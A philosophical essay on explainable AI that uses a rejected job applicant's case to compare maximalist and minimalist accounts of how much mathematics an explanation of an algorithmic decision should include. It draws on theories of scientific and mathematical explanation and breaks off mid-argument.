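# How much mathematics belongs in the explanation of an AI decision: maximalist and minimalist accounts

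## How an algorithm decides, and what it means to ask why

Employers, lenders, hospitals and courts use machine-learning algorithms to help decide whom to hire, who gets a loan, whether a scan shows a tumour and which defendants are likely to reoffend. Often nobody, including the people who built the algorithm, can readily tell why it produced a particular output. The field of explainable AI develops methods for finding out. Researchers in the field and philosophers interested in it disagree about what a proper explanation contains, particularly how much of the algorithm's mathematics it should include.

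In *Mathematical Decisions & Non-causal Elements of Explainable AI* (2019), the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh imagines Nora, a competent job applicant rejected by an algorithm that a company uses to sift applications. Nora wants to know why she was rejected. She wants an explanation that is empirically or mathematically true, not a just-so story, which makes sense of events whether or not they happened that way.

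Real applicants ask for much the same. Olckers, Vidler and Walsh (2022), in *What Type of Explanation Do Rejected Job Applicants Want?*, surveyed 141 people who had recently applied for jobs through an Australian platform. Of the 130 who said what they would like an explanation to contain, 53 percent wanted to know why they had been unsuccessful, and thirteen asked for the truth, honesty or the "real reason". The platform had emailed nearly 13,000 members, so those who replied may have had the strongest feelings. The questions were also about employers in general, whether or not they used algorithms.

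### From an applicant to a decision

Kasirzadeh has in mind supervised learning, in which an algorithm learns from past cases whose outcomes the company already knows. Before learning can start, somebody has to turn hiring into a mathematical problem by choosing features, the measured attributes that the algorithm receives as input. Kasirzadeh mentions an applicant's age, level of education and length of previous employments. Each has to be expressed as a number, and the calculation leaves out anything that isn't measured.

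The designers also have to choose a target variable, the quantity the algorithm learns to predict. The company presumably wants good employees, but "good employee" is not a quantity. In Kasirzadeh's example, staff turnover is expensive, so the designers define a good employee as one likely to stay a long time and make length of employment the target variable. Another company might have chosen sales figures or supervisors' ratings.

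Next come the training data: records of past employees, each pairing a set of feature values with the time that person stayed. The learning process searches for a function that gets from the features to the target with as little error as possible. What counts as little error depends on the loss function, a formula that scores the mistakes. A common choice is the mean squared error,

(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − f̂(xᵢ))²

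where n is the number of past employees, yᵢ is how long employee i really stayed, xᵢ is that employee's list of features, and f̂(xᵢ) is the function's prediction. An error of one year adds 1 to the sum and an error of three years adds 9, so one large miss counts for more than several small ones. Training adjusts the numbers inside the function, called weights, again and again in whichever direction lowers the loss. When it stops, the company has its learned function. If the algorithm is a deep neural network, built from many layers of simple units joined by weighted connections, the learned function is far too complicated for a person to read.

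All of this happens before Nora applies. When she does, the company converts her CV into the same list of features and feeds it to the learned function, which outputs a score, here a prediction of how long she would stay. A further rule has to turn that score into a decision, such as a cutoff or a ranking in which the top ten applicants get interviews. Under a ranking, whether Nora gets an interview depends on who else applied, even though her score does not.

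The organisation that calculates the score may not be the one that applies the rule. In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on such a case, involving SCHUFA, a credit agency whose scores other firms use. Górski (2026) recounts in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that the court read the EU's rules on automated decisions broadly enough to cover an outside agency's score if the firm making the decision "draws strongly" on it.

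### Several questions in one

The question "Why did the algorithm reject Nora?" can be about any of these steps. *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (Kasirzadeh, 2021) breaks it up by step.

Someone who asks why may want to know why this input led to this output. We then take the learned function as given and identify the features of Nora's that the low score depends on, such as her short stays in earlier jobs. Most methods in explainable AI answer this kind of question, many by changing the input slightly and observing what happens. *Explaining AI with the help of philosophy* (Chen, 2024) describes one such method for images, ReX, from Hana Chockler's team at King's College London. ReX feeds an image classifier many slightly altered copies of a picture to find a small set of pixels, such as a bird's tail, that is enough by itself to produce the label "peacock". One can do the same with a CV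 by changing one entry at a time.

One can also ask why the company ended up with this learned function rather than another. The answer lies in the training data and the loss function. Kasirzadeh points out that if the data covered only applicants under 24, the algorithm would learn different patterns than it would from a wider sample, and Nora might fare differently with the same CV.

Or Nora may be asking why the company described her by these features and judged her by how long it predicted she would stay. Kasirzadeh imagines that Nora has overcome extremely difficult circumstances, that society thinks this matters for hiring, and that the measured features don't show it. An answer about her short stays in earlier jobs would then be correct but would not address her real complaint.

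Finally, she may be asking why an algorithm decides such things at all. Kasirzadeh contrasts statistical calculation with a Rhode Island judge's decision in 2019 to dismiss a speeding charge against a 96-year-old man. The man had been driving his son, who had cancer, to the doctor, and the judge called him "a good man". Kasirzadeh doubts that anyone could measure the consideration that moved the judge and feed it to a neural network.

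The answers to these questions are compatible. It can be true both that Nora's short stays lowered her score and that they did so because the company chose to predict longevity. But nobody can assess a claim to have explained the rejection without knowing which question it addresses. Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, makes the same demand of the accounts language models give of why people choose as they do. The target must be stated first, because otherwise there is nothing definite for the account to be right about.

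### What does the explaining, and compared with what

*Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) calls the sentence describing what is to be explained the explanandum, and the sentences that account for it the explanans. In one example, the explanandum describes how the mercury in a thermometer drops briefly before rising when the thermometer is plunged into hot water. The explanans combines particular facts (the tube is glass, the water is hot) with general laws about how glass and mercury expand. The paper requires the explanandum to follow logically from the explanans, which must contain at least one law, be open to empirical test, and be true.

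In Nora's case, the explanandum is "the algorithm rejected Nora". A candidate explanans would contain her feature values, the learned function and the cutoff, and the rejection follows from these by arithmetic. The learned function is hardly a law of nature, but some philosophers have since stopped requiring laws, arguing that biology and economics explain a good deal with generalisations that have exceptions.

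The demand for truth is closer to what Nora cares about. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the explanans be well supported by the evidence available at the time, but rejected the idea. Under that weaker standard, an account could be a correct explanation one year and stop being one the next, when contrary evidence turned up. They preferred to say that such an account had never been a correct explanation.

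They also noticed that everyday explanations leave out most of the explanans. People say that a car overturned because a tyre burst, though nobody could have predicted the accident from the burst tyre alone. "Because you never stayed long in a job" is abbreviated in the same way, since it mentions one fact about Nora and omits the learned function, the target variable and the cutoff.

The question also usually leaves out the alternatives the questioner has in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* summarises the theory of the philosopher Bas van Fraassen, in which asking why means asking why one thing happened rather than any of a set of alternatives, the contrast class. "Why is this conductor warped?" may mean why this one and not the one beside it, or why now when it was straight before, and the two versions need different answers.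 *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper urging computer scientists to read more social science, gives the general form as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q, the foil, is what the questioner expected.

Kasirzadeh's foil for Nora is Aron, who got the job. His CV is very similar to hers, except that he stayed longer in his previous jobs. If Nora asks why the company rejected her rather than him, the answer is the difference in their employment histories. The target variable and the loss function cannot explain the different outcomes, because they were the same for both applicants. Suppose instead that the company relied on a human recruiter until last year, and that this recruiter would have interviewed Nora. If she asks why the company turned her down this year when it would have interviewed her last year, her employment history does not answer the question, because the recruiter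 and the algorithm would have seen the same history. The explanation has to mention the switch to an algorithm and what that algorithm predicts. The choice of foil therefore largely determines whether facts about Nora or facts about the procedure can explain the outcome.

People rarely say which foil they have in mind, and *Explainable AI* warns that it may be hard to find out. Practitioners quoted in *Questioning the AI* (2020) reported that users ask why mostly after a surprise, and often mean "why not what I expected?" One complained that a tool gave a garment's boot cut as the reason for its poor prospects but didn't show whether a skinny cut would have done better. Rejected applicants don't all have the same foil in mind. When Olckers and colleagues let respondents choose only one kind of content, 39 percent wanted to know how their own profile would have to change, which compares them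 with a different version of themselves. Another 24 percent chose the characteristics of the successful applicants, which is the comparison with Aron, and 26 percent chose the main factors the employer used to tell applicants apart.

### Explaining, justifying and being understood

An explanation of a decision does not have to show that the decision was right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax may be justified because it could reduce child obesity, but the government introduced it partly because some ministers own shares in a company that makes low-sugar drinks. Their shareholdings help explain the tax without justifying it.

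The same gap appears in Nora's case. Kasirzadeh supposes that gender is among the features and that Nora was rejected because she is female. That explanation could be true and easy to understand, but Kasirzadeh denies that it is a good one, because there are legal and ethical objections to using gender in this way. It seems clearer to call it a good explanation of an unjustifiable decision. The explanation would certainly be useful to Nora if she took the company to court.

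*Explaining Explanations* (2018), a survey of the technical field, marks this difference by separating "why" questions from "why-should" questions. Some of Nora's questions can be either. "Why these features?" has a historical answer, perhaps that the personnel department already held the data. It also calls for a defence, which would have to show that the features are relevant to the job. "Why an algorithm at all?" is mostly a request for a defence.

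Górski thinks people chiefly need a justification. People expect a judge to give reasons based on the facts and the law, not to report which neurons fired during deliberation. Górski argues that a bank that refuses credit should likewise justify its decision, and that technical details of its model are no substitute. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) ties explanation and justification more closely. It treats an explanation, which identifies the main factors that led to a decision, as one part of a justification, which also shows that the decision was right and just. The closer tie looks preferable for someone in Nora's position, because without it a company could give her excellent reasons for her rejection that had no influence on her score, and she would be back with the just-so story.

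An explanation can also be correct without helping everyone understand. The Stanford Encyclopedia's survey of theories of explanation notes that general relativity explains why the sun bends starlight, but that this explanation may enlighten a physicist and mean nothing to a layperson. Kasirzadeh accordingly distinguishes explanation, which depends on the facts, from interpretation, which depends on what the audience already knows and values. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) instead defines a good AI explanation by how well it fits the recipient's mental model, so an explanation that is good for an engineer may be bad for an applicant. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) reports that some philosophers allow that a simplified, strictly false model can still help a person understand.

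People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to whether they have understood anything. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) reviews experiments with "placebic" explanations, which look like explanations but have no useful content. In some of these experiments, placebic explanations increased people's trust or their agreement with an AI classifier. Work on chess puzzles by the same team measured performance, and people given explanations they could act on did significantly better than those given placebic ones.

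Maximalists and minimalists disagree about how much an explanation of a decision as consequential as Nora's should include. Maximalists include the mathematical representation of her case and the statistics and optimisation behind the learned function. Minimalists hold that an explanation need only contain what its audience can understand and use, such as the few features that counted against her.

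## The maximalist and minimalist accounts

Kasirzadeh appears to have coined the labels "maximalist" and "minimalist" in her 2019 paper about Nora, and the researchers she has in mind do not seem to call themselves minimalists. She describes the minimalist conception as covering explanations "understandable by a specific group of people", and the maximalist one as drawing on the technical and mathematical processes that generate the outcome.

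These definitions are not strictly opposites, since the minimalist definition concerns who can understand an explanation and the maximalist definition concerns what it contains. An account of the loss function written for the company's engineers would satisfy both. Much of the apparent disagreement between the two camps comes from this difference.

### Five questions and five levels

Kasirzadeh's 2019 paper divides Nora's "why" into five questions: which of her features caused the rejection, which correlated with it, which statistical assumptions and optimised function shaped it, what part the training data played, and which quantifiable features went into the decision. Kasirzadeh writes that answering all five explains the decision "maximally", at least from an algorithmic point of view. She thinks that answering only the first two, as most methods do, falls short of the field's aims, which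 include building trust and helping people discuss whether anyone should use the algorithm.

She then sorts the possible answers into five levels, from most global to most local. The global levels concern how the company set up the whole procedure, and the local ones concern patterns in the data and particular cases. Each level has background assumptions, which affect whether a given audience will accept the explanation.

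| Level | What explains Nora's rejection | What the audience has to accept |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The way the company turned the hiring situation into numbers for the network's input layer | Measurable quantities can stand in for what matters about a candidate |
| Statistical and optimality | The statistical laws and the optimisation that shaped the learned function | Statistical calculation about groups is a proper way to decide about an individual |
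| Correlational | Features, such as gender or the length of earlier jobs, that go together with the outcome | Certain goals and norms, for instance about a correlation between ethnicity and rejection |
| Causal | Features that brought the outcome about | Methods for extracting causes from data suit this kind of problem |
| Example-based | A similar applicant who fared differently, such as Aron | The training data are appropriate and inclusive |

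The lower three levels roughly follow the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ranking of causal questions, which goes from noticing that things occur together, to predicting what an intervention would do, to working out what would have happened if things had been different. Kasirzadeh presents her hierarchy as an extension of Pearl's.

The levels and the questions do not match one to one. No level covers the question about training data, and data quality appears only among the assumptions behind example-based explanations. This is a little odd, because the data shaped the learned function whether or not anyone mentions Aron.

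The order of the levels partly reflects dependence, since the company has to choose its features before anyone can find correlations among them. This does not imply that a structural explanation makes a correlational one redundant. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (2021) sorts explanations by the interventions they help people make, and it likewise allows that one kind may depend on another without replacing it.

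To illustrate the background assumptions, Kasirzadeh imagines an institution that believes Nora's dignity bears on the hiring decision and that nobody can weigh it on the same scale as her measured features. Kasirzadeh says the institution will disagree with the company's explanation if it explains the rejection by correlations among those features. As in the case where the algorithm rejects Nora for being female, the explanation may be correct, and the real objection is to the procedure. Kasirzadeh's own distinction between explanation and interpretation allows for this.

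Engineers make assumptions too, when they build explanation methods. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) concludes that a seemingly small technical change to a method may amount to a different view of what explanations are and whether we can know them. *Position* (2026), which calls for firmer foundations in the field, gives the example of LIME, a popular method that varies the input. LIME requires someone to define which inputs count as similar, but it is unclear what aspect of the explanation this setting is meant to control. If the company used LIME to tell Nora which features counted against her, the short list she received would rest on a mathematical choice that she never saw.

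### How much she claims

Kasirzadeh thinks maximal explanations may be pointless when little depends on the outcome, as when an algorithm sorts pictures of cats, and she allows that a minimal explanation is sometimes sufficient. She concedes that lay people might not understand the structural and statistical levels, but she does not think this is a reason to dismiss those levels. She also sees no need to ask which kind of explanation is correct, because the different kinds complement each other.

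She still starts from the maximal account because she thinks it is simpler to cut a full explanation down than to build a minimal one up. This seems right as far as it goes. Someone with the training data, the loss function and the learned function can work out that short stays lowered Nora's score, but that fact alone isn't enough to work out the loss function, because training with many different loss functions could have produced the same pattern.

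The argument gives the company a reason to keep a full record, but no particular reason to send it to Nora. A shorter account also requires someone to choose what to leave out, and that would usually be the company. Kasirzadeh recognizes this danger. A bank might tell a rejected applicant that it would have approved her if she had had John's age and salary. She could easily understand this, but a firm could use such explanations to hide "the true main reason". That is a good reason to let somebody outside the firm see the full account, though not necessarily the applicant, who may be the person least able to check it.

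### The 2021 revision

In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, Kasirzadeh replaced the five levels with six kinds of explanation in two groups. Design explanations cover the representation of the case, the training data, and the mathematics and optimisation. The training data now have their own category. Feature-based explanations deal with one output at a time, and are correlational, causal or example-based, as before. "Representational" replaces "structural", which is an improvement because in 2019 she had used "structural" for both the choice of features and the network's architecture of nodes and connections.

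The background assumptions became a second axis, called values. For training data, one value judgement concerns inductive risk. Any prediction may be wrong, so somebody has to decide how much each kind of mistake matters. Rejecting a person who would have stayed for years is a different mistake from hiring one who leaves in a month, and overall accuracy does not show which is worse. For example-based explanations, somebody has to choose the comparison. The company could compare Nora with someone other than Aron, and that might make a different feature look decisive.

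A third axis covers stakeholders. Other researchers had proposed six roles: the creators, operators and examiners of a system, the executors who make decisions with it, the people whose data trained it, and the decision subjects. Kasirzadeh added "normativity thinkers", her term for the philosophers, social scientists, ethicists and others who criticise such systems.

The meaning of "maximalist" shifts once Kasirzadeh adds audiences to the framework. Early in the paper, she adopts a maximalist perspective by setting aside what particular stakeholders need to know, but later she writes that a maximalist conception has to factor those needs in. The two uses are compatible if the maximal account is an inventory of everything that explains the outcome, and different people draw on different parts of it. She no longer uses the word "minimalist" in the later discussion. She still permits a shorter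 version of the framework in some contexts, but only "if sufficient justification is provided", so anyone who wants to leave something out has to justify it.

### The whole story and the part one tells

Philosophers of science debated a similar question long before anyone worried about hiring algorithms. Railton's *Probability, Explanation, and Information* (1981) begins with a difficulty for the view that every explanation must contain a law. Scientists readily accept the explanation that a Geiger counter is clicking because the rock next to it contains uranium, even though it contains no law.

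To deal with such cases, Railton imagines an ideal explanatory text. For an event with causes, this text would describe every link in the causal network leading up to it, including all the mechanisms, and derive all the laws from theory, at every level of analysis. It would be "the whole story" and might be infinitely long. An ordinary remark carries explanatory information to the extent that it reduces someone's uncertainty about what the ideal text contains. Explanations therefore lie on a continuum, with the remark about uranium some way above zero and a physics textbook much higher.

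Railton admits that this makes it very easy to explain something a little. Even the statement that the ideal text has more than a hundred words would count, though he places it at the bottom of the scale. *Position* lists "Can any type of information qualify as an explanation?" among the open questions for explainable AI. Railton would answer that nearly any true information about the ideal text can, and that its explanatory value depends on how much of the text it illuminates.

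Railton's ideal is the ability to produce any part of the text, though nobody has to write it all out. A person with that ability would still fit each explanation to its context, having "no need to flaunt it". The argument about cutting down supports a similar conclusion, that the company should be able to fill in any part of the story of Nora's rejection and then tell her the part she needs. But Railton measures explanatory information for someone who already understands all the terms in the text. Nora may never have heard of a loss function, so she could learn nothing from a sentence that ranks high on his scale.

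In *Causal Explanation* (1986), David Lewis came to a similar view, restricted to causes. He holds that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history. The causes of a car crash include the icy road, the bald tyre and the drunk driver, but also the availability of petrol and the birth of the driver's paternal grandmother. Lewis calls the full truth about this history the "whole explanation" and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could know or convey it. All actual answers to why-questions are partial. More correct information is better, other things equal, but an explanation can also fail because it tells the hearer what he already knows, addresses the wrong question, or gives him more than he can handle. Lewis adds that none of this is peculiar to explanation and that the same would be true of telling someone about the trams and trains of Melbourne.

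If a full explanation is the whole causal history, then an account of Nora's rejection is incomplete without the loss function, but also without the grandparents of the engineer who chose it. Every explanation anyone has ever given is incomplete in this sense, so it can hardly be a defect. Maximalists therefore need a reason to insist on the loss function and not on the grandparents. Kasirzadeh's reason is presumably that design choices embody social, moral and political assumptions, which people can question and the company may have to defend. If so, the "full" explanation she wants is far smaller than Lewis's, and has to be only full enough for people to assess the decision.

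Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatics of Explanation*, denies that there is a whole explanation. He borrows an example from the philosopher Norwood Russell Hanson, in which a doctor attributes a road death to multiple haemorrhage, a barrister to the driver's negligence, a carriage-builder to a defective brake and a civic planner to tall shrubbery at the turning. He argues that, in a certain sense, one cannot combine these answers. The planner takes the state of the brakes as given and claims that without the shrubbery the accident need not have happened, while the carriage-builder takes the shrubbery as given and makes the same claim about the brakes. On this view, explanation relates a theory, a fact and a context. An omniscient being would have all the information needed to answer any particular question, but that information would not itself be an explanation.

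Nora's case has the same form. One can hold the algorithm fixed and ask what would have happened if she had stayed longer in her earlier jobs, or hold her CV fixed and ask what would have happened if the company had chosen to predict sales. Both answers can be true, and the company can give her both. Lewis, discussing a similar dispute about the cause of a crash, thinks the parties disagree only about which part of the causal history is most salient. So van Fraassen's point is compatible with the different kinds of explanation being complementary, but it is a reason not to assume that a document containing all of them would answer any one question better.

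Van Fraassen holds that context selects only among scientifically relevant factors, so an appeal to context does not let companies offer any explanation they like. If the algorithm never received Nora's handwriting, directly or indirectly, her handwriting cannot explain the rejection in any context. The philosopher Wesley Salmon doubted that a purely pragmatic theory could accommodate this kind of objective relevance. Lloyd and Anderson (1993) recount in *Empiricism, Objectivity, and Explanation* that Salmon looked to Railton's ideal text for help.

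### Three questions under one label

Someone who calls an explanation "maximal" might mean any of three separate things: that it includes many factors, that it is stated mathematically, or that it is more than a layperson can take in.

Lewis's whole explanation contains an enormous number of factors, but mathematics has no independent role in it, because he holds that particular events have only causal explanations. Buijsman defends roughly the opposite view in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*. On this view, a machine-learning system is an abstract mathematical object, distinct from any physical computer that runs it. When we say that longer stays would have raised Nora's score, we are describing how a function's output depends on its input, not the electrical events in the company's server. If this is right, even minimalists cannot avoid mathematics, since "because of your short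 stays" is already a mathematical explanation, although it mentions only one feature and no formula.

The company could also describe the mathematical design in everyday words. It could tell Nora that it wanted to predict how long people would stay, that it based its predictions on the records of past employees, and that it treated one large error as worse than several small ones. That covers the target variable, the training data and the loss function without any symbols. Kasirzadeh writes that part of the explanation must be "framed in terms of the mathematical structures" of the decision situation. It is unclear whether the plain version would satisfy her, but it should if the purpose is to let people challenge the company's choices.

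Many theories of explanation leave out the recipient. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) argues that even philosophers who value causal information for its usefulness tend to do this. The recipient gets more attention in explainable AI, but people sometimes claim that decision subjects are not interested in a model's inner workings, and wrongly infer that the inner workings are irrelevant to them. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, points out that this claim is ambiguous. Nora may not want the optimisation procedure explained to her, but she may still want an explanation of her rejection that draws on it. The inner workings can be part of the explanans without being part of the explanandum. Räz adds that such an explanation may offer insights that nobody could get by treating the model as a black box.

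Knowing who will receive an explanation does not settle what it should contain either, because one person, such as Nora, could easily have different goals in the same week. According to *Addressing the Selection Problem in Explainable AI* (2026), only some techniques can resolve a given user's uncertainty. A person who wants a different decision next time needs a counterfactual explanation, which shows how changing a few features would change the decision, while a person who wants to learn about the domain may do better with a more global explanation.

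### Weak, middle and strong theses

Maximalism comes in three strengths, each with a corresponding minimalist denial. In the table, "design facts" are facts about the representation, the statistical assumptions and the optimisation.

| Strength | Maximalist thesis | Minimalist denial |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | Design facts help to explain a consequential decision | Design facts are mere background, and only the features explain the decision |
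| Middle | A full explanation of a consequential decision includes the design facts as well as the features | An explanation that answers the question asked is complete without the design facts |
| Strong | The explanation given to the decision subject must include the design facts | The decision subject need only receive what they can understand and use |

The middle thesis is the maximalist account proper. The minimalist account, as people usually put it, is the denial of the strong thesis. A person can therefore accept both accounts by holding that the full explanation of Nora's rejection includes the loss function and that nobody needs to tell her about it. To get from the middle thesis to the strong one, a maximalist must also assume that companies owe people the full explanation of decisions about them, which is a moral or legal premise that no theory of explanation can supply.

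Kasirzadeh holds the weak and middle theses. She argues that the mathematical elements partly determine the outcome and so must appear in its explanation. She does not go as far as the strong thesis, because she makes concessions about lay people and low stakes. Railton would probably accept the middle thesis, because the algorithm's design is clearly part of the whole explanation. He would probably reject the strong thesis, because he would fit the explanation to its context. Lewis could agree that the designers' choices belong in the whole explanation, because choices are events with effects, but he would not accept that the mathematics also explains the outcome. Van Fraassen could accept the weak thesis for questions about the design, but he would reject the middle one, because he thinks an explanation can be full only relative to a question.

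Buijsman accepts at least the weak thesis and gives a good example. Some facial-recognition systems were far less accurate for people with darker skin because the training data consisted mainly of lighter-skinned faces. Making the data more representative reduced the gap significantly. The fact being explained is a pattern across many outputs, which makes the relevance of the design easier to see than in a single rejection.

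The supposed minimalists deny rather little. In *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018), Brent Mittelstadt, Chris Russell and Sandra Wachter seek explanations "comprehensible and useful to expert as well as non-expert stakeholders", and suggest contrastive ones. Tim Miller also recommends these in *Contrastive Explanation* (2018), partly because they are smaller and simpler. If someone asks why a bird is not a magpie, mentioning its beak, feathers, wings and feet does not help, because magpies have those too. A good answer mentions the magpie's white colouring and larger wingspan. These proposals are about what to tell people, and a maximalist of the middle sort can accept them. Zerilli (2022) sets a different kind of limit by considering only explanations that purport to justify automated decisions. Górski, who thinks technical details are no substitute for a justification, rejects the strong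 thesis but need not reject the others.

Kasirzadeh does accuse Miller of going further, writing that his long survey of the field "entirely dismisses" non-causal explanation. But in the passage she quotes, Miller acknowledges that there are definitions of non-causal explanation and only declines to discuss them, calling them "out of scope".

To really oppose her, a minimalist would have to attack the middle thesis or the weak one. The minimalist can use van Fraassen's theory against the middle thesis. If Nora's foil is Aron, their employment histories already answer her question, and adding the loss function would only answer a different one. A maximalist can reply that Nora may not know enough about the design to ask the question that matters most to her. To attack the weak thesis, the minimalist would have to argue that the mathematics only describes a causal process and that the causes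 alone explain the decision. Miller's survey doesn't argue this in the passage at issue, but Lewis's claim that events have no non-causal explanations comes close.

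## Whether mathematics explains or only describes

A minimalist who denies that design facts explain anything has to claim that the mathematics in a hiring algorithm only describes causes, and that the causes alone explain the decision. Philosophers of science have long debated such claims using much simpler examples. Kasirzadeh draws on their debate and shows how mathematics might explain something with the example of a mother who cannot divide 23 strawberries evenly among her three children. She then moves on to machine learning without discussing the objections to this example, some of which also apply to Nora's case.

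All sides accept that mathematics is good at describing causes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mathematical Explanation* gives the example of Halley's comet. Mathematics helps explain why the comet takes 75 years to complete its orbit, but it does so by describing a cause, the sun's gravity. They disagree about whether mathematics ever does more than this.

### Strawberries and bridges

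In *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, Lange (2013) describes a mother who tries to share 23 strawberries evenly among three children without cutting any. Lange thinks she fails because 3 does not divide 23. The same fact explains why she fails every time.

His other main example dates from 1735, when the mathematician Leonhard Euler considered whether anyone could walk through the town of Königsberg and cross each of its seven bridges exactly once. The bridges joined four land masses, and the answer depended on how many bridges touched each one, a number mathematicians call its degree.

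| Land mass | Degree |
|---|---|
| Island in the river | 5 |
| North bank | 3 |
| South bank | 3 |
| Land to the east, between two arms of the river | 3 |

Each time a walker passes through a land mass, they use two bridges, one to arrive and one to leave. If the land mass has an odd degree, one bridge is left over, and the walker can use it only by starting or finishing there. A walk has one start and one finish, so Euler's condition is that either none of the land masses or exactly two have an odd degree. If the network is connected, meeting this condition also guarantees that the walk is possible. Königsberg had four land masses with an odd degree, so the walk was impossible. Adding a bridge between any two of them would have made it possible by leaving only two with an odd degree.

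Lange contrasts this with other reasons why everyone might have failed. Perhaps nobody ever thought of turning left after a particular bridge, or someone stood ready to shoot anyone who tried to cross. These would be ordinary causal explanations, and if one of them were true, a luckier or braver walker might still succeed.

### Explanation by constraint

Lange argues that the mother's failure is more necessary than any causal law could make it. She would still have failed if gravity had been stronger or strawberries had been made of iron, because the arithmetic constrains every possible way of handing out 23 things, including ways that the actual laws of nature forbid. Lange calls such explanations non-causal because they show that the outcome was inevitable without relying on a description of what caused it.

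These explanations may still mention causes. On most theories of causation, having 23 strawberries was a cause of the mother's failure, since with 24 she would have succeeded. Lange accepts this but holds that the number belongs in the explanation because it helps make success impossible, not because it is a cause. Much of the later criticism targets this fine distinction.

One might object that the explanation implicitly relies on causal facts, such as that strawberries do not multiply when someone hands them out and that bridges do not vanish when people walk over other bridges. Lange replies that we already take these facts for granted when we ask the question. If a bridge collapsed during a walk before the walker reached it, we would not count her walk as a way of crossing Königsberg's bridges.

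His most elaborate example is a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the weight of another. Why does it have at least four positions in which it can rest? For a simple one, we can write down the forces and solve the equations, and we find that each arm must point straight up or straight down, which gives four combinations. But there is another way. Two angles fix the pendulum's position, and each angle goes round in a circle, so the possible positions together form the surface of a doughnut. If we treat the pendulum's energy at each position as a height, we get a landscape on that surface, and the resting positions are its lowest points, highest points and saddle points (like mountain passes). A theorem about such landscapes states that

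minima − saddles + maxima = 0.

There must be at least one minimum and one maximum, so there are at least two saddles, and at least four resting positions altogether. The forces do not matter here, so the argument works equally well for a double pendulum with lopsided weights and springs attached, although its equations would be quite different. Lange adds that solving the equations separately for two such pendulums would make it look like a coincidence that both have at least four resting positions.

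Lange does not count every indispensable use of mathematics as a mathematical explanation. To work out the electric field near a long charged wire, a physicist has to know that a certain integral equals 2. But the calculation adds up what each piece of the wire contributes to the field, so it describes causes. Lange also warns that whether an explanation is mathematical can depend on which fact we want to explain. Some biologists think cicadas emerge after a prime number of years because this helps them avoid predators with cycles of their own. A 13-year cicada coincides with a four-year predator every 52 years, while a 12-year cicada would coincide with it every 12. Lange thinks the fact that cicadas have prime cycles has a causal explanation, because natural selection is a causal process. In his view, only the narrower fact that prime cycles give some protection against such predators has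 a mathematical explanation.

### The reply that mathematics only represents

A natural reply is that numbers stand for the physical facts that do the explaining. *Mathematical explanation and indispensability arguments* (2009) defends the view that mathematics "indexes" quantities. A reading of 40 degrees picks out a state of a patient's body. That state explains why the patient is sweating, and the number 40 is only our label for it. On this view, the labels wouldn't explain anything even if science couldn't do without them.

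Much of this literature is about whether numbers exist. Some philosophers argue that we should believe in them if our best explanations need them. In *On the ‘Indispensable Explanatory Role’ of Mathematics*, Saatsi (2014) responds by separating "thick" explanatory roles, which would commit us to the existence of mathematical objects, from "thin" ones, which would not. Nora has no stake in whether numbers exist, so a thin role would be enough for Kasirzadeh's purposes.

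Jansson and Saatsi (2016), in *Explanatory Abstractions*, challenge Lange more directly. They hold that an explanation, causal or not, works by telling us what the outcome depends on and how. The mother's failure depends on the number of strawberries. With two fewer or one more, she could have succeeded. They doubt that we would have an explanation if we knew only that failure with 23 was mathematically necessary, and not what would have made success possible. If we also learned that 24 would have worked, we would have a thin explanation. The necessity is the same in both cases, so it can't be what makes the second an explanation.

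Jansson and Saatsi treat Königsberg in the same way. Suppose the king wants to make possible a tour that ends where it began, and can afford at most two bridges between any two land masses. There are only several hundred such arrangements, and his servants could test them all with models. They would find that a tour is possible in exactly those arrangements where every land mass has an even number of bridges. They could then tell the king why his town has no tour and what to build, without knowing any graph theory. Jansson and Saatsi call this explanation shallow but genuine. Like Euler's explanation, it does not depend on the bridges' materials or the laws of physics, so this independence cannot be why Euler's is better. Euler's is better because it answers more questions about what would happen if things were different, including in towns with more land masses or more bridges.

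In *Mathematics and Explanatory Generality*, Knowles and Saatsi (2021) conclude that when mathematics makes an explanation more general, it contributes only by making facts about physical dependence easier for creatures like us to grasp.

This is a good argument against treating necessity as the source of explanatory power, but it is less clear that it removes mathematics from the explanation. The king's servants know that the even arrangements work, but they don't know why, and Jansson and Saatsi admit that this is an obvious further question. The even arrangements work because every visit uses two bridges, which is a simple mathematical fact.

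The philosopher Kuorikoski argues that if explaining means tracking objective dependence, there cannot be any mathematical explanations. What look like mathematical explanations are either very abstract descriptions of mechanisms or new ways of conceiving the fact to be explained. He thinks the main problem is supplying truth conditions for claims about what would happen if a mathematical fact were different. We know what it would mean for a mother with 23 strawberries to have 24 instead, but it is much harder to know what would have happened if 23 had been divisible by 3.

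### Running the explanation backwards

*The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations* (Craver and Povich, 2017) makes a different objection, based on a well-known problem for Hempel and Oppenheim's theory. Explanations have a direction, but a deduction can often be reversed. For example, the height of a flagpole and the angle of the sun explain the length of the pole's shadow. We can also deduce the pole's height from the shadow and the angle, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

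Craver and Povich show that one can reverse each of Lange's examples. In one reversal, Mary's pile does not contain 23 strawberries because all three children got equal shares and 3 does not divide 23. In another, either none or two of Königsberg's land masses had an odd number of bridges in some later year because Marta walked through the town and crossed each bridge exactly once. These arguments have the same form as Lange's and use the same mathematics, but they are bad explanations. Marta's walk is evidence about the layout of the bridges, but the town's building decisions explain that layout.

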